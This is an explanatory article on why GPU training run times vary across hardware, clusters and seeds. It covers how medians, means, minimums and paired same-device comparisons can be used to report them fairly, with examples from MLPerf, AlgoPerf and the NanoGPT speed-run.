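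The first pass through the data can be slower than later ones because the job has to fetch the files from shared storage. On later passes, it may read them from the machine's own memory instead. A short timing test can therefore give a misleading estimate of how long a full run will take.

Run times can vary even on a single machine. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) ran a language model on four Nvidia A5000 GPUs in one machine, five times for each of seven workloads. Run times varied by 1% for the workload with the largest batch, which kept the GPUs busy, and by 7% to 18% for the others. The paper suggests that small timing delays on the machine's processors add up when several GPUs have to coordinate, but says a detailed trace would be needed to confirm this.

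On several of these workloads, the first three runs were fast and the last two were about a quarter slower. Random delays would be unlikely to produce that order repeatedly. A lasting change after the third run, such as another job starting on the machine, seems more likely.

Some clusters also let several jobs use the same GPU. The GPU then usually switches between them, so two jobs that could each keep it fully busy both take about twice as long. Jobs that often leave the GPU idle slow each other down less. They still compete for memory bandwidth and share one power limit, so one job can lower the clock speed for the other. Some newer GPUs can be divided into partitions with their own memory and compute units, which reduces this interference, but each partition is slower than a whole GPU.

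Sinha and colleagues always reserved whole machines, so their figures include none of these effects. They note that this is normal on supercomputers, but that cloud and company clusters may assign GPUs individually.

### Preemption and restarts

Preemption means the scheduler stops a running job to free its GPUs for a more urgent one. The stopped job usually returns to the queue and later continues from its last checkpoint. It has to load the program and data again and repeat any work done since that checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints.

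Suppose a job needs ten hours of computing and saves a checkpoint every hour. The scheduler preempts it twice. Each time, the job waits three hours in the queue and takes ten minutes to restart. It also has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint, which adds about an hour in total. The job uses the GPUs for about 11 hours and 20 minutes, but finishes about 17 hours and 20 minutes after it first started. If each restart creates a separate entry in the cluster's records, an author who reads only the last entry might report a few hours.

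The six hours in the queue should not count as run time, and neither should the wait before the first start. The job did use the GPUs during the extra 80 minutes, but that time reflects the scheduler's decisions rather than the method's speed. The job may also restart on a different GPU model, in which case its total time combines work done at two speeds.

Hardware failures also make run times vary, but they rarely interrupt small jobs. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, an eight-GPU job would stop about once every 260 days.

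### Persistent and transient variation

Persistent variation stays with a particular device, as when a chip needs more power than its neighbours. Transient variation comes and goes with temperature, network traffic or other jobs. Comparing different GPUs with repeated tests on the same GPU helps to show which dominates. The studies measured spread in different ways, so the figures are best compared within each row:

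| GPUs | Spread between GPUs | Spread on the same GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, Nvidia V100 | 8% | 0.12% |
| Longhorn, Nvidia V100 | 9% | 0.44% |
| Corona, AMD MI60 | 7% | 6.06% |
| Perlmutter, Nvidia A100 with 40 GB | 12% | about 2.5% |
| Frontier, AMD MI250X | 15% | up to 12% |

On the Nvidia clusters, most of the variation comes from lasting differences between individual GPUs. Sinha and colleagues found that eight of the ten slowest Longhorn GPUs in the matrix test were outliers when training ResNet-50. Wawdhane and colleagues found a gap of up to 7.7% between GPUs in one machine, and it persisted over a week.

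Sinha and colleagues repeated their test on Summit on every day of the week for eight weeks and found a spread of about 8% each day. The same GPUs were very likely slow each day, because the results on any one Summit GPU varied very little. The daily spread alone doesn't show this, since different GPUs could have been slow on different days.

*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says that a GPU's performance variability is consistent over time, so operators need to measure it only once. The two AMD clusters are exceptions. Repeated tests on one Corona GPU varied almost as much as tests on different GPUs, so a single slow result there is weak evidence that the GPU itself is slow.

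Short delays largely average out over a long run. In Golden and colleagues' largest training run, step times appear to have had a standard deviation of about 6%. If the delays were independent, the total time for 1,000 steps would vary by only about 0.2%. Network congestion that lasts for hours does not average out, because it can slow an entire run.

Persistent variation doesn't average out if every run uses the same device. Five runs on one of Summit's slow GPUs would typically agree to within a fraction of a percent, yet all five would be 6% to 7% slower than runs on the fastest GPUs. The small standard deviation would make the time look precise, even though a different GPU could have given a clearly different result.

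## What does reporting the median run time correct, and what does it leave uncorrected?

The median largely removes the effect of a few runs that took much longer than the rest. It doesn't correct for anything that slows most of the runs, such as a slow GPU. On a cluster with two GPU types, the median can make identical methods look very different if most runs of one method use the slower type and most runs of the other use the faster type.

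### Why run times are skewed

Suppose five runs of one configuration take 60, 61, 62, 63 and 140 minutes. The mean is 77.2 minutes, which is longer than four of the five runs. The median is 62 minutes, and would still be 62 if the slowest run had taken 500 minutes.

Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, explain why run times often look like this. They treat a program's run time as a fixed minimum plus a series of delays:

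run time = t₀ + X₁τ₁ + X₂τ₂ + …

Here t₀ is the time the program needs if nothing interrupts it, τ₁ is the length of one kind of delay, and X₁ is the number of times that delay occurs during the run. None of the added terms can be negative, so interference can make a run much longer than t₀ but never shorter. As a result, many run times fall near the minimum, with a long tail of slow runs.

A processor can sometimes run faster than usual, for example by raising its clock speed. Chen and Revels assume that the user has set the machine to maximum performance, which rules this out. Users of a shared cluster often can't change such settings, but the time such speedups save is usually small compared with a delay that doubles the run time.

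The skew also makes the usual error bar misleading. The five times have a standard deviation of 35 minutes, which gives a 95% interval for the mean of 34 to 121 minutes. The lower end is not credible, because no run finished in under 60 minutes.

The median protects against delays only if they are uncommon. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of an 80-minute delay. The median of five runs includes the delay only if at least three runs are delayed, which happens 0.9% of the time. If the chance of a delay is 40%, this happens 32% of the time. If the chance is above 50%, the median usually includes the delay, and adding runs makes this more likely.

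### Four summaries of the same runs

A trimmed mean drops the same number of runs from each end and averages the rest. Here it drops the fastest and slowest runs.

| Summary | Value in minutes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77.2 | How much time does a run use on average, including delays? |
| Median | 62 | What time do half of the runs beat? |
| Trimmed mean | 62 | How long do the middle runs take on average? |
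| Minimum | 60 | How fast can the job run when almost nothing delays it? |

Deleting the 140-minute run gives a similar figure, 61.5 minutes. But the author then has to decide which runs count as outliers, and might use a different standard for each method, whereas the median and the trimmed mean are calculated by a fixed rule.

Common timing tools summarize repeated runs differently. PyTorch's *Benchmark Utils* (2020) recommends repeated measurements and the median, which it calls "more robust than mean". Python's *timeit* prints the fastest of five repetitions by default, and its documentation says the minimum is probably the only number worth looking at. The timer in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, returns the mean by default.

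The documentation can also be wrong about the default. In Triton-Ascend, a version of Triton for other chips, *triton.testing.do_bench* is documented as returning the median, but it returns the mean by default. An author who trusted the documentation would report a mean as a median.

These tools mostly time short pieces of code. Authors who time whole training runs usually calculate the summary themselves, so a reader can't infer from their software which summary statistic they used.

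### The case for the minimum

If delays can only add time, the fastest run has the smallest total delay and is therefore the closest to t₀. The Swift developer Michael Gottesmann, whose explanation appears in *Detecting Changes*, described searching for the fastest run as looking for the "speed of light" of a computation.

Chen and Revels also found the minimum run time more repeatable than the median. They timed a short program in the Julia language that sums selected elements of an array, in 100 trials of 10,000 measurements each. The trials formed two clusters, one slower than the other, and they investigated briefly but found no way to predict which cluster a trial would fall into. The mean, median and trimmed mean all jumped between two values from trial to trial, while the minimum stayed near a single value. Julia's developers use the minimum to check proposed changes to the language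 on more than 1,300 benchmarks, and they treat an increase of 30% or more as serious.

Fijalkowski (2016), in *Tool to run Python microbenchmarks*, objects that the minimum also hides slowdowns that are part of the program's normal performance. The speed of some operations depends on how the computer happens to arrange data in memory, and users experience the slow cases too. Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, adds that Chen and Revels' method relies on delays being rare and independent of earlier ones. Delays are not independent when a GPU stays hot for an hour.

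Both objections matter more for training runs than for short programs. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a delay in any given minute. A one-hour run then has a 55% chance of finishing without a delay, but a ten-hour run has only a 0.2% chance. Even the fastest of five ten-hour runs will almost certainly include some delay.

Chen and Revels also assume that the program does exactly the same work every time. That is roughly true of a training run with a fixed number of steps. But if training stops when the model reaches a target score, some seeds need more steps than others, and the minimum comes from the luckiest seed. The minimum also tends to fall as runs are added, just as the best score rises, so an author with ten runs has an advantage over one with three. The minimum works well for comparing two versions of a short routine on one machine, but it is a poor choice as the main figure to report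 for training time.

### A slow GPU shifts every summary

If every run of a method used a GPU that is 8% slower than normal, the median would be 8% too high, or 67 minutes instead of 62 in the example. The mean, the trimmed mean and the minimum would rise by the same percentage, because the slowdown affects every run equally.

Sinha and colleagues used medians to avoid one-off outliers, and the lasting differences between identical GPUs still remained.

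Repeating a measurement until it looks stable doesn't solve this either. PyTorch's timer has a mode that keeps measuring until the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is less than 10% of the median, or until it reaches a time limit. A consistently slow GPU meets the 10% threshold as easily as a fast one.

Melis argues more generally that, without assumptions about how the machine's state changes, no amount of repetition guarantees a correct estimate of one program's run time. For example, if room temperature stays constant throughout an experiment, the runs provide no evidence of how the program performs at other temperatures. This limitation applies to both the mean and the median. Melis therefore recommends estimating the difference between programs within one experiment, where they share many of the same conditions.

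### Two GPU types, two medians

Suppose two identical methods, A and B, are each run five times, and a run takes 60 minutes on one type of GPU and 100 on another. The scheduler gives A three fast GPUs and two slow ones, and gives B two fast and three slow. The median run time is then 60 minutes for A and 100 for B, so reporting the median doesn't correct for the difference in hardware.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Gap |
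|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean (fastest and slowest run dropped) | 73.3 | 86.7 | 13.3 |
| Mean | 76 | 84 | 8 |
| Minimum | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Assigning one run to a slow GPU instead of a fast one moves the median by 40 minutes, because the middle run is then one from a slow GPU. Someone who reports only medians would conclude that A is 1.67 times as fast as B.

If each run has an even chance of getting either type, the median of five runs is equally likely to be 60 or 100. Two identical methods therefore get different medians half the time, and a quarter of the time the new method appears 1.67 times as fast as the old one.

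More runs may not help much. If exactly half the GPUs are fast, the two methods' medians come from different GPU types half the time, for any odd number of runs. If 60% are fast, this happens 43% of the time with five runs per method and still 26% of the time with 25.

The two means differ even more often, about 75% of the time with five runs and an even split, but the gaps are smaller. The difference between the means has a standard deviation of 12.6 minutes, which shrinks with more runs, compared with 28.3 minutes for the medians. The minimums differ only if exactly one method never gets a fast GPU, which happens 6% of the time. But the minimum doesn't measure how either method performs on the slower GPU.

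Bernstein (2025), in *Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings*, found the same problem in real data. He helps run a large collection of speed tests for cryptographic software. The collection reported medians from the start because interruptions often distorted the means. One of the tested programs creates an encryption key by making random attempts until one succeeds. Each attempt has about a 29% chance of success, so two attempts are enough in 49.4% of cases, and the true median falls just past the jump in run time from two attempts to three.

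The median of 93 measurements was about 270 million processor cycles, while the true median is about 320 million. Bernstein notes that even 10,000 measurements could easily give either value.

One proposed alternative to the median is the average of the values between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles, a trimmed mean that keeps only the middle quarter of the data. In about 2.5 million sets of timings from one computer, this trimmed mean differed from the median by more than 1% in about 5,900 sets, or 0.24%. At the extremes, it was 21% lower or 40% higher than the median. The median was therefore adequate for nearly all of these sets, but it could be badly off where timings jumped between values.

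Bernstein's average helps little with five runs, because the middle quarter then consists mostly of the middle run. In the mixed-GPU example, it still gives 64 minutes for A and 96 for B. Reporting a separate time for each GPU type removes the false difference, because A and B both take 60 minutes on one type and 100 on the other.

### How uncertain a median is

A simple interval for the median needs no assumption that run times are normally distributed. By definition, each run has a 50% chance of being slower than the true median. The range from the fastest run to the slowest misses the true median only if all n runs fall on the same side of it, so for independent runs:

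probability that the range contains the true median = 1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

This gives 75% for three runs, 93.75% for five and 96.9% for six, so a 95% interval of this kind requires at least six runs. With ten runs, the range from the second-fastest to the second-slowest is enough, at 97.9%.

In the first example, the median's interval goes from 60 to 140 minutes. The delayed run sets the upper end of that interval but has no effect on the median itself. Five runs are too few to show whether such delays are rare or affect nearly half of all jobs.

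Bootstrapping three or five runs doesn't provide the missing information, because the "95%" interval for the median is again the range from the fastest run to the slowest.

These probabilities are also valid only if the runs are independent samples of the conditions the author wants to describe. Five runs on one GPU measure run time on that GPU. If the claim is about the whole cluster, the machine may be the right unit of analysis, as Krishnamachari explains. Fifty runs on two machines would then count as two observations, each a single number summarizing one machine's runs.

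When there are no large delays, the median is also less precise than the mean. If run times are normally distributed, the median of many runs has variance πσ²/2n, which is 57% higher than the mean's σ²/n. With five runs, it is 43% higher. An author who has exclusive use of a machine and whose run times are close to symmetrical gets a more precise figure from the mean.

### When the mean is the right figure

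The mean is the right summary for total compute and cost, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total. The five runs in the first example used 386 minutes in total, but five times the median is 310 minutes, which is 20% too low. Anyone renting the GPUs by the hour also pays for the time lost to the delay.

The median run time of several jobs together is generally not the sum of their medians, whereas means do add up this way. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes on 60% of a cluster's GPUs and 100 minutes on the rest. Its median run time is 60 minutes and its mean is 76. If two such jobs run one after the other, each assigned to a GPU independently, they take 120 minutes in total 36% of the time, 160 minutes 48% of the time and 200 minutes 16% of the time. The median total is 160 minutes, although the two medians add up to 120. The mean total is 152 minutes, which is twice 76.

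The mean is also the right summary for energy, but authors should measure the energy of each run instead of multiplying its time by a fixed power. A GPU waiting for data usually draws less power than one doing calculations, so a run that takes twice as long need not use twice the energy.

*Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) advises using the arithmetic mean for amounts such as run time in seconds, but the harmonic mean for rates. Suppose a job that processes 6 million images takes 60 minutes on one run and 100 minutes on another. The speeds are 100,000 and 60,000 images per minute, and their arithmetic mean is 80,000. But together the two runs processed 12 million images in 160 minutes, or 75,000 per minute, which is the harmonic mean of the two speeds.

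The mean of a few runs predicts future run times poorly if delays are rare and long. If each job has a 10% chance of an 80-minute delay, delays add an average of eight minutes per job. But 59% of five-run experiments would contain no delayed run, so their means would include none of this added time. The cluster's records of many similar jobs give a better estimate.

### What a reader needs beside the median

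A table entry of "62 minutes" could come from a single run, from five runs between 60 and 63 minutes, or from the example with the 140-minute delay. It could also come from five runs on a slow GPU that would have taken 57 minutes on a typical one. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the paper also reports the spread, the number of runs and the hardware used for each.

Speed-ups are even harder to check, because they combine the uncertainty of two run times. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, looked at 122 papers on programming languages and computer systems. Of these, 65 reported a change in performance as a ratio of run times, but hardly any mentioned the uncertainty of that ratio.

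Krishnamachari recommends reporting the number of runs, the mean, the median if it differs, a measure of spread, and high percentiles such as the 95th. Five runs are too few to estimate a 95th percentile, so the slowest run has to serve as a rough guide to how long delays can get.

The choice of spread measure matters too. The interquartile range in the first example, 61 to 63 minutes, does not show the delay, while the full range does. With many measurements, however, a single outlier can dominate the full range. *Detecting Changes* describes a Swift benchmark report that marked a change as doubtful if the old and new ranges overlapped. Almost every change was marked, so the mark was nearly useless.

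For three to ten training runs, the simplest solution is to list each run's time and GPU model, in an appendix if necessary. A reader can then calculate any of the four summaries, spot a delayed run, and see whether one method ran on the fast GPUs more often.

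## How do researchers make run times comparable?

The most reliable way to compare two methods' run times is to run both on the same GPU and time the same parts of each job. A slow GPU slows both methods, so most of the effect cancels in the ratio of their times. When that is impractical, researchers can restrict timed runs to one GPU model, assign runs to machines at random, or measure each machine's speed before the job starts.

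### Timing a job on one GPU

A Python program puts each GPU operation in a queue and moves on without waiting for it to finish, so a timer in the program can stop too early. If the program takes 2 milliseconds to queue a training step and the GPU takes 50 to carry it out, a timer that stops once the step is queued will report 2 milliseconds.

PyTorch's *torch.cuda.synchronize* function solves this by making the program wait until the GPU has emptied its queue. A program can also use CUDA events, which are markers that it places in the queue. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker.

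The first few steps are also unusual. The program is still loading libraries, reserving memory and choosing kernels, which makes them slow, while the GPU is still cool and may run at a higher clock speed than it can sustain. A sound procedure is therefore:

1. Run untimed warm-up steps until the time per step settles.
2. Synchronise, then start the clock.
3. Run several hundred steps without synchronising between them.
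4. Synchronise again, stop the clock, and divide by the number of steps.

Synchronising after every step can slow down the job being timed, because it stops the program from preparing the next step while the GPU works.

### What should the clock include?

Sadiev's (2026) dissertation on optimisation methods, *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps*, reports two times for each run, "GPU Time to Best" and "Wall Time to Best". Sadiev measured them using CUDA events and synchronisation, included validation and testing, and did the runs one at a time on a single GPU.

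Sadiev notes that these times don't measure communication latency. That matters because some methods in the dissertation compress the messages machines send each other during training. On one GPU, compression still takes computing time, but the measured times don't reflect the communication time it is meant to save.

Time to best also needs to be read together with the score, because it is short for a method that stops improving early at a poor score and long for one that keeps making tiny gains.

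Other papers time much less of the job. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) also uses CUDA events but excludes data loading, validation, logging and saving checkpoints. The inputs are already on the GPU when timing starts.

Including validation in the run time can change the size of a speed-up. If 1,000 training steps take 100 seconds and validation takes another 20, a method that cuts step time by 10% cuts total time by only 8.3%. Step time is the better measure of an optimiser's own cost, and total time is closer to what a user experiences. Comparing one paper's step time with another's total time would be a mistake.

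Time spent before the timed job matters too. *Learning to Bias* (2026) studies particle filters, which estimate a hidden state by tracking many weighted guesses. Its run times cover everything from the first guesses to the final estimate, but exclude the time spent training a neural network that one filter uses. This is reasonable if people use the trained network many times. If training took ten hours and saved one second per use, the network would save time overall only after 36,000 uses.

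Benchmarks can set a rule for what counts as run time. *MLPerf HPC* (2021), a benchmark for scientific machine learning on supercomputers, includes the time needed to copy the dataset to where the job will read it. Copying can be an important part of the work when datasets are massive.

### Profilers and locked clocks

A profiler, which measures how long each part of a program takes, can change the times it measures. Nvidia's Nsight Compute, for example, locks the clock speed of the GPU's calculating units, often below their normal speed. At a lower clock speed, calculations take longer, but memory access takes about the same time.

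*Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that relying on profiler timings can reverse a conclusion. According to the profiler, one change to a program reduced its run time by 8.3%, but the wall-clock time rose by 1.0%. Another change appeared to add 8.3% but reduced wall-clock time by 0.5%. Profilers are useful for finding where time goes, but authors should confirm any claimed speed-up by measuring wall-clock time.

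Fixing the clock speed can still help when comparing two versions of a program. An improved version may draw less power, which lets the GPU run at a higher clock speed and makes the improvement look larger. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) therefore runs a matrix multiplication for about 1.5 seconds after a one-second warm-up, fixes the clock at the median speed measured, and times both versions at that speed.

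The paper calls the extra speed-up artificial, but users who don't fix their GPU's clock speed will benefit from it too. Researchers can fix the clock speed to isolate the effect of the code, or let it vary to measure what most users will get. One second seems too short for a large GPU to reach a steady temperature, so it may not hold the chosen speed through a long job.

### Why comparing on the same device works

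Suppose method A takes 60 minutes on a typical GPU and method B takes 54, and another GPU of the same model is always 8% slower:

| | Typical GPU | Slow GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60.0 minutes | 64.8 minutes |
| Method B | 54.0 minutes | 58.3 minutes |
| B's time divided by A's | 0.90 | 0.90 |

B takes 10% less time than A when both run on the same GPU. But if A runs on the typical GPU and B on the slow one, B appears to save only 3%. If they swap GPUs, B appears to save 17%.

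Dividing one method's time by the other's cancels out the GPU's speed. If methods A and B take a and b minutes on a typical GPU, and this GPU takes d times as long for both, the ratio is (b × d)/(a × d) = b/a. Subtracting the times doesn't remove d, so B finishes 6 minutes sooner on one GPU and 6.5 minutes sooner on the other.

This assumes that the GPU slows both methods equally. If B mainly depends on memory speed, it might still take 54 minutes on the slow GPU, and the ratio there would be 0.83. Each ratio would be correct for its own GPU, so a claim about the whole cluster needs paired runs on several GPUs.

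Researchers usually average such ratios with the geometric mean. If B takes half as long as A on one GPU and twice as long on another, the ratios of B's time to A's are 0.5 and 2. Their geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, so the methods count as equally fast. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes B look slower, but dividing A's times by B's would also give 1.25 and make A look slower.

The order of the runs matters if the GPU gradually changes speed. For example, if two identical methods each run twice on a GPU that is warming up, the four runs might take 60, 61, 62 and 63 minutes. Method B then looks two minutes slower if the order is A, A, B, B, but both methods average 61.5 minutes if the order is A, B, B, A.

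*Arithmetic Simplicity in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) used this alternation to compare AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a simplified version. Each of the 20 trials timed both optimisers for 5,000 steps on the same processor, after 100 warm-up steps, and their order switched between trials. The simplified version was faster in all 20 trials and reduced the average step time by about 9%. If the two were equally fast, one of them would win all 20 trials only about once in 500,000 experiments.

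The practical gain could still be tiny. The measurement covered only the optimiser's update, which took 46 microseconds, and the saving was about 4 microseconds per step. If the rest of a training step took 10 milliseconds, the whole step would be only 0.04% faster. The percentage might be larger for a model whose update takes up more of each step.

### Timing runs on a shared cluster

Many schedulers let users reserve a whole machine, which stops other users' jobs from competing for its processors, memory and GPUs. Run times can still vary because of delays on the shared network and differences in speed between chips. A one-GPU job on a reserved eight-GPU machine also leaves seven GPUs idle, and filling them with the user's own jobs brings back some of the interference.

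Authors can also ask the scheduler for a single GPU model, which leaves only the differences between nominally identical GPUs.

If the methods can't share a GPU, researchers can assign runs to GPUs at random, so that differences between GPUs add noise but not bias. The speeds of Summit's GPUs had a standard deviation of about 1.5%. With five runs of each method on randomly chosen GPUs, the difference between the means would therefore have a standard error of about 1%. Five runs would be enough to detect a 5% speed-up but not a 1% one.

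Letting the scheduler decide where and when jobs run is not the same as assigning them at random. A method that needs more memory may always run on newer GPUs, and jobs submitted at night may run when the network is less busy.

Researchers can measure run times separately from scores. They can train with many seeds on whichever GPUs are free, then time a few hundred steps of each method on one reserved GPU. *Learning to Bias* times all its filters on the same machine so that hardware differences can't distort the comparison. But a short test on one machine doesn't show how long a full job will take when the network or storage is busy.

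### Measuring the device before each job

Researchers can also run the same short program before every job. If it normally takes 10 seconds but takes 10.8 on the assigned GPU, that GPU is 8% slower than normal for this program. A job that then takes 64.8 minutes would take about 64.8/1.08, or 60 minutes, on a typical GPU.

The reference program has to use the hardware in the same way as the job. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested the A100 GPUs of a university cluster with two programs. The speed of a matrix multiplication varied by up to 5%, while the speed of a program that mainly moved data in memory varied by less than 0.05%. Correcting the run time of a memory-bound job with the matrix test could therefore add an error of several per cent to a time that was already comparable.

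Timing a few hundred training steps of the baseline method often gives a better reference, because those steps include the same kinds of calculation and data loading as the real job. Repeating the test after the job shows whether the machine's speed changed in the meantime.

The software should match too. The reference calculation in *Performance vs Portability in Heterogeneous HPC Environments* (2026) took 351 seconds on one machine. Running the software in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, added about 1 to 20 seconds. The paper warns that a long run in a container doesn't necessarily mean the hardware is faulty.

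### Why advertised speed is a poor conversion factor

It is tempting to convert times between GPU models using their advertised calculating speeds. Suppose a new GPU is rated four times as fast as an old one but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Multiplying a time on the new GPU by four should then give the time on the old one:

| What limits the job | Time on old GPU | Time on new GPU | New time × 4 |
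|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 100 minutes | 25 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Memory bandwidth | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Data loading | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 400 minutes |

The conversion works only for the first job. For the others, it makes a method that ran on the new GPU look two or four times slower than it is. Real training usually mixes all three kinds of work, so a measured ratio for a similar job is much safer.

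### Adjusting times or declining to compare them

*RadOncGym* (2026), which compares methods for planning radiotherapy, reports adjusted run times. It excludes time spent in the cluster's queue. Some of the methods call language models over the internet, so it replaces the measured delay of each call to GPT or Claude with the average delay of similar calls made when there was little congestion. If a method reuses a stored result, its reported time still includes the time taken by the original calculation.

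This adjustment prevents a busy provider from making a method look slow, but it covers GPT and Claude and not a third model, Qwen. Calls to Qwen keep their measured times because the researchers recorded no waiting for access to it. Qwen could still have answered more slowly when busy, and its times would include that delay, while those of GPT and Claude would not.

Other researchers publish run times but don't rank methods by them. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2026) present LACE, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs that classify data in tables. They did all runs on a shared cluster with mixed hardware. They list the run times in an appendix but decline to compare them, and describe their experiment as "not a strict compute-parity benchmark".

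*Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes* (2026) calls its run times "indicative only" because three runs shared one workstation. Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle (2026), in *Flexible Intensities Matter*, used a cluster with several GPU models and reported the total GPU-hours. This total helps others budget for similar work on similar hardware, but it doesn't show which method is faster.

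Such statements are much better than presenting the times as a fair comparison, but they are less convincing if the same paper then promotes a speed-up based on those times.

### Counting steps, tokens or operations

Counts of training steps, tokens or arithmetic operations don't depend on which GPU ran the job. But the number of steps doesn't reflect how long each step takes, and the number of tokens doesn't reflect how much computation each one needs. The number of arithmetic operations leaves out time spent moving data or waiting.

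*ORACLE* (2026) shows how to deal with the first problem. Its method corrects each update an optimiser makes while a neural network learns to solve differential equations. The correction makes every step slower, so the paper compares methods first after the same number of steps and then after the same elapsed time. A method whose steps take 25% longer saves time only if it reaches the same result in fewer than 80% of the steps.

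The number of examples processed per second can also be a misleading measure. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) points out that some changes raise it but make training take longer overall. For example, a larger batch might let a GPU process 20% more images per second but require 30% more images to reach the same accuracy. Training would then take 1.3/1.2 times as long, an increase of about 8%.

A count of model evaluations can miss time spent on other work. In *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes*, the time spent in the models closely followed the number of evaluations. But handling the outputs took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per run in one set-up and 10 to 40 seconds in another, a difference the count does not capture.

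Processor time is a separate measure that adds up the time of all processor cores. The 351-second reference calculation in *Performance vs Portability in Heterogeneous HPC Environments* used 10,795 seconds of processor time, or about three hours.

Researchers can report the number of steps in a run and the time per step on a named GPU. Readers with different hardware can then measure their own time per step and multiply it by the number of steps to estimate their run time.

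### Time to target: seeds change the number of steps

Some benchmarks measure time to target, which is how long a model takes to reach a fixed score. It equals the number of steps needed multiplied by the average time per step. Seeds mainly affect the number of steps, and hardware mainly affects the time per step.

If the two vary independently and not too widely, their relative standard deviations combine approximately as:

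(variation in time)² ≈ (variation in steps)² + (variation in time per step)²

*AIBench Training* (2020) lists how much the number of epochs needed to reach a target varied between repeated runs of several tasks. The last column below adds a hardware variation of 1.5%, about that of Summit's GPUs:

| Task | Variation in epochs needed | With hardware variation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 1.1% | 1.9% |
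| Face recognition | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Translation | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Speech recognition | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| Describing images | 23.5% | 23.6% |

The figures are rough because they come from four to eight runs per task. Still, differences between GPUs of the same model matter for image classification but are negligible for most of the other tasks. Large differences between GPU models would matter for every task. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) similarly found that the number of epochs varied up to 45 times as much as the time per epoch.

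Researchers can work efficiently by estimating the number of steps from many seeds on any available GPUs and measuring the time per step separately on one carefully controlled GPU. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* does something similar, calculating the time axis of one of its training curves from measured step times.

The choice of target score also affects how much the time to reach it varies between seeds. If scores differ between seeds by 0.15 points and are rising by 0.1 points per epoch, the time to target varies by about 1.5 epochs. If the target is so high that scores are rising by only 0.01 points per epoch as they approach it, the time varies by about 15 epochs, and some runs may never reach the target. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* notes that scores also fluctuate more early in training, so a very low target isn't ideal either.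 Some of its targets are slightly below the best published results.

Results need to include runs that never reach the target, because leaving them out makes an unreliable method look fast. These runs have no finishing time, so a mean over all runs can't be calculated, but a median can if more than half the runs succeed.

### The rules of MLPerf and AlgoPerf

MLPerf Training, run by the industry group MLCommons, mainly compares computer systems, so participants choose their own hardware. They have to train the same model as the reference program in the Closed division but can use other models in the Open division.

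MLPerf participants run each task a set number of times, discard the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* explains that the organisers chose the number of runs by testing how much results varied. Vision tasks needed five runs for 90% of results from the same system to fall within 5%, while other tasks needed ten for 90% to fall within 10%.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining uncertainty at very roughly ±2.5% for image tasks and ±5% for others. If ±5% covers 90% of results, the standard deviation is about 3% for the average of ten runs, and therefore about 10% for a single run. The single-run figure is close to AIBench's figure for translation. A task as variable as AIBench's image description task would need about 60 runs for the same precision.

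The number of runs also depends on cost. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction* lists the minimums for an earlier round, version 3.0: three runs for a large language model, five or ten for most other tasks, and 40 for outlining organs in medical scans. With three runs, discarding the fastest and slowest leaves only the median.

For a language-model task in version 6.0 of its benchmark, MLCommons (2026) requires ten runs "to average out noise". Participants may change only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the learning-rate warm-up. MLCommons also removed some sources of variation, including inconsistent initial weights and shuffling of the validation data. This is a good way to compare hardware, but a study of how reliably a method trains would need to keep the variation from initial weights.

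Another rule limits the benefit of lucky seeds. If a run reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference program with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons adjusts the run's result to the expected number of epochs. It doesn't make a similar correction for unlucky runs, although discarding the slowest run reduces their effect.

The fastest runs now take only minutes. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that a system with 8,192 GPUs trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 2.02 minutes. If the ±5% margin applies, the uncertainty is about six seconds either way. The result describes the whole system, including its network and software, so it doesn't show how fast a single GPU is.

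AlgoPerf, also from MLCommons, compares training algorithms instead, so it fixes the hardware. In its first competition, in 2024, every scored run used a machine with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. The organisers repeated each task five times and used the median time taken to reach the target. Participants whose methods needed tuning could try five hyperparameter settings in each repetition, and only the fastest setting counted.

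### A speed-run decided by fractions of a second

The NanoGPT speed-run is an informal public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the project's home page, the model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on web text, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Participants may change the model and training method but not the sequence of training text.

Because loss varies between runs, an early 2025 copy of the *modded nanogpt* rules requires participants to submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their mean loss is 3.28 or lower.

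In practice, participants fix the number of steps in advance and check whether the average loss is low enough, so seeds affect the loss but hardly affect the time. In May 2026, for example, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a change to the model that allowed 30 fewer training steps. This lowered the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

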